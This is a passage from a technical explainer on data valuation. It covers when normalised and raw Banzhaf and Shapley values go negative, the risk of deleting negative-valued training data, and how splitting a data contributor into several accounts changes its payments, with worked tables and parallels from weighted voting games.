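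Researchers who study voting divide each raw Banzhaf value by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to one. This index is never negative because voting games are monotone. An extra supporter never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so the raw values are already zero or positive. The division itself doesn't guarantee this, and in the three-example game it gives c a value of −0.04. The belief that normalised Banzhaf values can't be negative may come from assuming that what holds for voting also holds for data.

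| Treatment | Banzhaf result for c | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | −0.01 | No effect on average |
| Scaled to add up to v(N) | −0.0128 | No effect on average, but the other signs may be reversed |
| Rescaled to [0, 1] | 0 | The lowest value in the dataset |
| Value clipped at zero | 0 | Useless or harmful |
| Marginal contributions clipped | 0.03 | Never raises any score |
| Absolute marginal contributions | 0.07 | Never changes any score |
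| Divided by the sum | −0.04 | In a voting game, never decides the outcome |

### Signs that are wrong by chance

An estimate can be negative simply because of which coalitions came up and how the training runs turned out. In the noisy illustration, the score rises with every added example, so all 1,000 true values are positive. The chance that an average example nevertheless gets a negative estimate is:

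| Evaluations | Permutation sampling (Shapley) | MSR (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 39% |
| 1 million | 20% | 19% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The two columns nearly match because the estimators have almost the same relative error here. At 100,000 evaluations, about 400 of the 1,000 examples would look harmful, all because their estimates have the wrong sign.

In Wang and Jia's test with CIFAR-10 images, leave-one-out and Shapley values varied between training seeds by much more than the values' own size. The sign from one such run is therefore weak evidence of whether an example helps or hurts the model, though the Shapley estimates used only 25 permutation passes.

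If the estimated sum of the Banzhaf values has the wrong sign, normalising flips the sign of every value. The sum is easier to estimate than any single value. In the illustration it is 0.018, with a standard error of 0.002 at 100,000 evaluations, so the estimate almost certainly has the right sign. At 1,000 evaluations the standard error is 0.02, and the estimate would be negative nearly one time in five. Shapley estimates from complete permutation passes avoid this problem because they always add up to v(N).

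A simple precaution is to treat an example as harmful only if its estimate is at least two standard errors below zero. In the illustration, this would flag about 12 of the 1,000 examples instead of 400, but it would miss many that do slight harm.

### Removing examples with negative values

The common practice of deleting all training examples with negative values can be a mistake even when the values are exact. Deleting one example changes the score by its leave-one-out value, but a semivalue also averages in the example's contributions to many smaller coalitions. In the three-example game, c has a negative Banzhaf value, but deleting it lowers accuracy from 0.82 to 0.80.

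Deleting several examples at once is even riskier. In the symmetric game, all three raw Banzhaf values are negative, but deleting all three examples leaves no data. The best choice is to keep exactly one, but we can't infer this from three equal values. If we delete one example and recompute, the other two each have a Banzhaf value of +0.05, yet deleting either one would raise the gain from 0.1 to 0.3.

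In practice the results are often good, mainly when the data contains many bad examples. Ghorbani and Zou deleted the negative examples and weighted the rest by their values, in five tasks where the training data differed from the data the model had to handle:

| Training data → test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs from a web search → expert images | 29.6% | 37.8% |
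| Veterinary notes from a university → notes from a private practice | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Unbalanced face photographs → balanced ones | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Handwritten digits from MNIST → digits from another dataset | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Email spam → text-message spam | 68.4% | 86.4% |

The gains are large, but the table combines deletion with reweighting, so it doesn't show how much deletion contributed.

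Experiments that delete data in order of value avoid this problem, although they don't test the negative examples separately. In *Optimizing Product Provenance Verification using Data Valuation Methods* (2025), deleting the points with the lowest Shapley values reduced the prediction error or left it unchanged, and deleting those with the highest values increased it. *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that performance was stable at first as the lowest-valued records were removed, and then declined.

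Selecting data by Shapley value seems to help more when the data is poor. In a study of data selection, Wang and colleagues estimated Shapley values from 40,000 evaluations and compared the top-valued subsets with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On clean datasets, the top-valued subsets were about as good as the average random subset and much worse than the best. When many labels were wrong, they matched or beat the best random subset. In a clean dataset, many negative values are likely to reflect noise or redundancy, and deleting those examples gains little.

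For language models, the main positive evidence is that Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 faster after deleting the text with negative values. Those values come from a single training run, so their sign means something different. It shows whether the text pushed that model towards better validation performance at the steps where it appeared, and it can change during training. When the validation text was about mathematics, general web pages had positive values in the first few steps, then negative ones, and finally values near zero. Some of the deleted text may have been good but unlike the validation data. Deletion guided by influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example from the finished model, also sped up training, though slightly less. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have found that influence estimates can correspond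 only weakly to the effects of filtering a language model's data.

Other ways of dividing credit may separate harmful data better. The least core divides the total so that the largest gap between what a coalition could achieve alone and what it receives is as small as possible. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) tests a variant of it against the Shapley value by deleting training points in steps of 5% and refitting the model each time. The variant did better in nearly all comparisons.

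Checking a deletion by retraining takes little compute compared with the valuation. In the noisy illustration, deleting 400 good examples whose values were wrongly estimated as negative would lower accuracy from 0.887 to 0.884. This drop is smaller than the noise in a single training run, so retraining once would probably not reveal it. About 60 runs on the full data and 60 on the reduced data would be enough to detect it, compared with the 100,000 runs that produced the values.

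## Why can splitting one contributor into several lower its raw Banzhaf total but raise its normalised one?

If a buyer pays for data by its value, a contributor can open several accounts and divide its data among them. Each account is a separate player, and the contributor collects the sum of their values. The split gain is the change in that sum compared with entering once. In the same game, the split gain can be negative for the raw Banzhaf value and positive for the normalised one, because a split can also lower the other players' raw values, and a normalised payment depends on the contributor's share of the raw total.

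### Two contributors who need each other

Burnat and Davidson use a case with two contributors, A and B, whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart. A then enters as k accounts, so the game has k+1 players. A coalition scores 1 if it contains B and all k accounts, and zero otherwise.

All k+1 players are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/(k+1). A's total rises from 1/2 to k/(k+1), and the split gain is

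k/(k+1) − 1/2 = (k−1)/(2(k+1)).

For the raw Banzhaf value, a player adds something only if all k others are already in the coalition, which has probability 1/2^k. A's k identities therefore total k/2^k. A had 1/2 before the split, so splitting changes its total by k/2^k − 1/2.

The normalised Banzhaf values are also equal for interchangeable players and sum to 1, so here they are the same as the Shapley values.

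| Accounts k | A's raw Banzhaf total | Raw split gain | B's raw Banzhaf value | A's Shapley or normalised Banzhaf total | Split gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.667 | +0.167 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | +0.3 |

Every value in the table is positive, and only the change in A's raw total is negative. With three accounts, A's raw total falls by a quarter and B's falls by three quarters, so A's share rises from one half to three quarters.

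The same reasoning applies to other games. Let A be the splitter's raw total and O the sum of everyone else's raw values. The normalised payment is v(N)·A/(A + O). Dividing the same data among more accounts doesn't change v(N), so if both totals are positive, the normalised payment rises exactly when A shrinks by a smaller proportion than O.

No other way of normalising would remove the gain from splitting in the two-contributor game, because any rule that gives interchangeable players equal shares and distributes exactly v(N) must give each account 1/(k+1). Burnat and Davidson use the case k = 2 to prove that a rule can't both give every account its exact Shapley value and prevent contributors from gaining by splitting.

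If n contributors are all needed, splitting one of them into k accounts multiplies its Shapley total by nk/(n+k−1) and its raw Banzhaf total by k/2^(k−1). With eight contributors and three accounts, the factors are 2.4 and 0.75.

### Where the claim about negative values came from

The idea that raw Banzhaf values go negative while normalised ones don't can be traced to this paper's wording. In the May 2026 version, Burnat and Davidson wrote that raw Banzhaf is "sometimes negative on Sybil attacks", in which one participant poses as several. They cited the formula above, but it gives a negative split gain, not a negative value. They also wrote that the main results table reported raw and normalised Banzhaf separately, but its only Banzhaf column for submitted accounts was raw.

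They corrected both points in the July version. They say the result is "not a claim that raw Banzhaf scores are negative" and that they report no normalised column for submitted accounts.

The results are easy to misread because the formulas give gains as differences, while the experiments report ratios of the total payment after the split to the payment before it. A split gain of −0.125 in the two-contributor game corresponds to a ratio of 0.75. A ratio below 1 means a loss, and the ratio can be negative only if exactly one of the two payments is negative.

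### Why two accounts leave the raw total unchanged

The raw split gain is zero at k = 2 because the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that two players' values sum to the value they would have if merged into one. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, list 2-efficiency as the axiom that, together with symmetry, linearity and a value of zero for players who add nothing, uniquely determines the Banzhaf value. This characterisation goes back to Ehud Lehrer in 1988.

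The proof is short. Call the accounts 1 and 2, let S be any coalition of the other players, and write v(S12) for the score of S with both accounts added. When account 1 joins, account 2 is present half the time, and the same holds with the accounts exchanged. Their average contributions are

- account 1: ½[v(S1) − v(S)] + ½[v(S12) − v(S2)]
- account 2: ½[v(S2) − v(S)] + ½[v(S12) − v(S1)]

The terms v(S1) and v(S2) cancel in the sum, leaving v(S12) − v(S), which is what the undivided contributor adds to S. This equality holds for every S, and therefore on average, whether or not the utility is monotone.

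The cancellation needs the fair coin. If every player joins with probability q instead, the split gain for a given S is

(1 − 2q)·[v(S1) + v(S2) − v(S) − v(S12)].

The bracket is positive if the two halves of the data overlap in what they add to the model's performance, and negative if they add more together than separately. The Shapley value averages over all q from 0 to 1, so splitting raises the contributor's Shapley total if the halves overlap mainly in small coalitions or add more together mainly in large ones. In the two-contributor game, the bracket is −1 when B is in S, which has probability q, and zero otherwise. The average of −q(1 − 2q) over all q is 1/6, which matches the table.

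### Three accounts can lose or gain

2-efficiency doesn't determine how a three-way split changes the raw Banzhaf total, but it makes the change easier to calculate. Merging accounts 1 and 2 doesn't change their combined value, so the split gain is the value of account 3 when the other two join separately, minus its value when they always join together.

For a coalition S of other players, let m(1) be what account 3 adds when account 1 is present and account 2 is not, and define m(2), m(none) and m(1,2) in the same way. If accounts 1 and 2 join separately, account 3 adds the average of all four. If they join together, it adds the average of m(none) and m(1,2). The difference is

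[m(1) + m(2) − m(none) − m(1,2)]/4,

averaged over all S. In the two-contributor game, only m(1,2) is ever nonzero. It equals 1 when B is present, which happens half the time, so the gain is −1/8.

Under the formula, a three-way split can also raise the raw total. Suppose the only contributor has data worth 1 and splits it into three parts, where any two parts earn the full score and one alone earns nothing. As one account, the contributor has a raw Banzhaf value of 1. After the split, each account adds 1 to the score when exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability 1/2, so the raw total is 1.5. The normalised total stays at 1 because there are no other contributors.

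Splitting can also reduce another contributor's payment. Suppose a second contributor, B, adds 1 to every coalition it joins. Before the split, A and B each have raw and normalised values of 1. After it, A's raw total is 1.5 and B's is still 1, but v(N) is still 2, so the normalised payments are 1.2 to A and 0.8 to B. The split raises both of A's totals and cuts B's payment by a fifth, although B's data are as useful as before. So raw Banzhaf values don't protect against splitting in general.

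Whether the three-way split raises or lowers the raw total depends on how account 3's contribution changes as the contributor's other accounts join. If the contribution drops steeply at first and then levels off, as on a typical learning curve, the split lowers the total. If the contribution peaks when one other account is present, the split raises the total.

Opening accounts without useful data doesn't change the other accounts' Shapley or Banzhaf values, because, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* points out, adding players who never change the score leaves the others' values as they were. Semivalues in general don't have this property.

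### Accounts that hold copies

A contributor can also give every account a full copy of its data. Han and colleagues show that if a second copy adds nothing, k extra copies make the raw Banzhaf total (k+1)/2^k times the original. For three accounts this is 3/4, the same factor as in the two-contributor game, although copies are perfect substitutes and A's accounts in that game are useless without one another. In both cases an account contributes in only one of the 2^k subsets of its k fellow accounts, which is the empty subset for copies and the full subset for A's accounts.

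If returns also diminish, the Shapley total approaches what the data would be worth alone as the number of copies grows.

Normalising weakens the Banzhaf value's protection, though not always enough to make copying pay. Take the earlier example in which a or b alone raises accuracy by 0.20 and the two together by 0.30, and let the owner of a submit it from several accounts:

| Accounts with a | Shapley total | Raw Banzhaf total | b's raw Banzhaf value | Normalised Banzhaf total |
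|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.124 |

Making one copy raises the contributor's normalised total, making two leaves it unchanged, and making three lowers it. Since b always adds at least 0.10, its raw value can't drop as sharply as B's did in the two-contributor game.

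Han and colleagues derive an exact condition for a semivalue to resist copying under these assumptions. The replicator's total can be written as a weighted average of its original contributions at each coalition size. Contributions are largest in small coalitions, so copying must not increase the combined weight on sizes 0 to p, for any p. Han and colleagues also construct a "robust Shapley value" that meets the condition by giving small coalitions less weight. Its values can sum to less than v(N), and scaling them up to that total would bring back the gain from splitting in the two-contributor game, where equal treatment and a fixed total determine the values.

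Slightly altered copies have a total value little higher than that of exact copies. If an altered copy adds at most ε to a coalition that already contains another version, the total value of the k+1 accounts is at most (k+1)ε higher than it would be with exact copies.

### An ordinary learning curve

Neither perfect complements nor perfect copies resemble most training data. A more typical case has eight contributors with 60 examples each and the earlier learning curve, U(s) = 0.9 − 0.4/√(s+1), without training noise. One contributor splits its 60 examples into three accounts of 20:

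| | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment when entering once | 0.0477 | 0.0069 | 0.0477 |
| Total for three accounts | 0.1001 | 0.0063 | 0.0587 |
| Ratio | 2.10 | 0.92 | 1.23 |

On this quite ordinary curve, the splitter's raw total falls by 8%, but its normalised total rises by 23% because each honest contributor's raw value falls by 28%. A random coalition contains none of the splitter's data half the time before the split, but only one time in eight after it, so the others' data are more often added to a model that has already learned much of what they offer.

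The Shapley total doubles mainly because the first player in an ordering gets by far the largest credit. A contributor with three of ten accounts comes first 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% before the split.

### The test with logistic regression

Burnat and Davidson tested splitting on their synthetic task, which has the same number of contributors and examples, and averaged over 50 random seeds. The table shows the attacker's total payment as a multiple of its honest payment:

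| Payment rule | Three-way split, no copies | Copies and extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount for every account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Same amount for every example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Beta Shapley | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The standard errors for Shapley and raw Banzhaf are between 0.02 and 0.04, so the raw total does fall after a pure split, but only by 7%. This is much less than the 25% loss when all the accounts are needed, and close to the 8% loss on the learning curve. The Shapley gain of 1.60 is well below the 2.4 that the formula gives for eight contributors who are all needed. The gain was 1.37 with two accounts and 1.78 with four.

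The attacker in the copying test also seems to have had three accounts, since paying every account equally multiplied its payment by 2.39. Three full copies would give a raw Banzhaf ratio of 0.75, within sampling error of the measured 0.70. But the attacker submitted only about twice its original number of examples, so the accounts cannot all have held full copies, and the match may be partly luck.

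The experiment supports the claim that splitting brings no gain under raw Banzhaf values on this kind of task, but it doesn't measure how much a splitter would gain under normalised ones. The learning curve suggests a moderate gain, but it is a rough guide at best, because it treats all examples as interchangeable and gives too high a figure for Shapley. The missing normalised column could be filled in without more training, because the models that give the raw values also give their sum and v(N).

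### The same question in voting

Political scientists have studied a similar puzzle, the "paradox of size", in which a bloc changes its power by dividing its votes. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) analyses how a split changes a voter's Banzhaf index, which is the normalised value. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) extends this work and adds a comparison with the Shapley value.

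In each game below, every voter has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. A voter of weight 2 then splits into two voters of weight 1. Each voter's raw value is calculated from the number of coalitions in which that voter is decisive.

| Quota | Weights before the split | Splitter's raw total | Raw value of each other voter | Splitter's normalised total | Splitter's Shapley total |
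|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.125 | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.375 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.33 → 0.17 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

The raw total does not change, as 2-efficiency requires. The normalised total rises when the other voters lose raw power and falls when they gain it. In the last game, the normalised total rises while the Shapley total falls, so the two measures can differ on whether a split helps the contributor.

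Splitting into two accounts can at most double a contributor's normalised total, and the reason carries over to any monotone utility. Half of all coalitions contain both accounts or neither, and in these the other players contribute what they did before. In the remaining coalitions they contribute at least zero, so their raw values can't fall by more than half. The corresponding limit for the Shapley total in a voting game with n voters is a factor of 2n/(n+1).

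A voter can also lose most of its power by splitting. Aziz and colleagues describe a voter heavy enough to win alone against many voters of weight 1. If it splits into two halves, neither of which can win alone, the small voters gain power. With 100 voters, its normalised total falls from 1 to 0.20, while its raw total stays at 1.

Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a contributor can gain by splitting is NP-hard for both indices. In random games, however, trying every whole-number split into two was enough to find a profitable split in more than 92% of games for each index, even though fewer than 45% of the splits were profitable.

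The Shapley and Banzhaf indices differ more when a contributor splits into more accounts. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) considers several large voters who can split as often as they like. Their combined Shapley power can't exceed twice their share of the votes, but the Banzhaf index has no finite limit of this kind.

Voting games have scores of only 0 or 1, so these results show what is possible in data markets, not what is typical.

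### When normalised payments keep a guarantee

Burnat and Davidson recommend that buyers pay by cluster. Splitting a contributor then leaves raw and normalised payments unchanged, provided that the clusters and their representatives stay the same and the rule for dividing each cluster's payment ignores the number of accounts.

Clustering is rarely perfect, and their general guarantee bounds the gain by how far the attack shifts the cluster values, plus estimation error. For normalised payments, the bound has an extra term that depends on the positive lower limit they require for S, the sum of the raw values. In the May version, this term was V·Σ/S_min, where V is the range of the utility, Σ is the total shift and S_min is the limit. This can be too small, because normalising multiplies an error in a cluster's own value by v(N)/S, and an error in S adds to that. The current bound allows for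 this with a term that contains the inverse square of the limit.

Burnat and Davidson report that the sum of the raw values stayed well above zero in their experiments, but it also has to be large compared with v(N). On the learning curve above, the eight contributors' raw values sum to 0.055 and v(N) is 0.38, so a shift of 0.001 in one contributor's raw value changes its payment by about 0.007, before counting the effect on the sum.

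The guarantee also depends on evidence that links the accounts. When the attacker's three accounts held different examples, clustering by similarity left the attacker's Shapley payment at 1.61 times the honest level, because the accounts had no similar examples to match. Clustering by true owner reduced it to 1.00. Even accounts with identical examples may belong to two people who collected them independently. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule based only on the data and the account names can both avoid paying one person twice and pay two independent people fairly.
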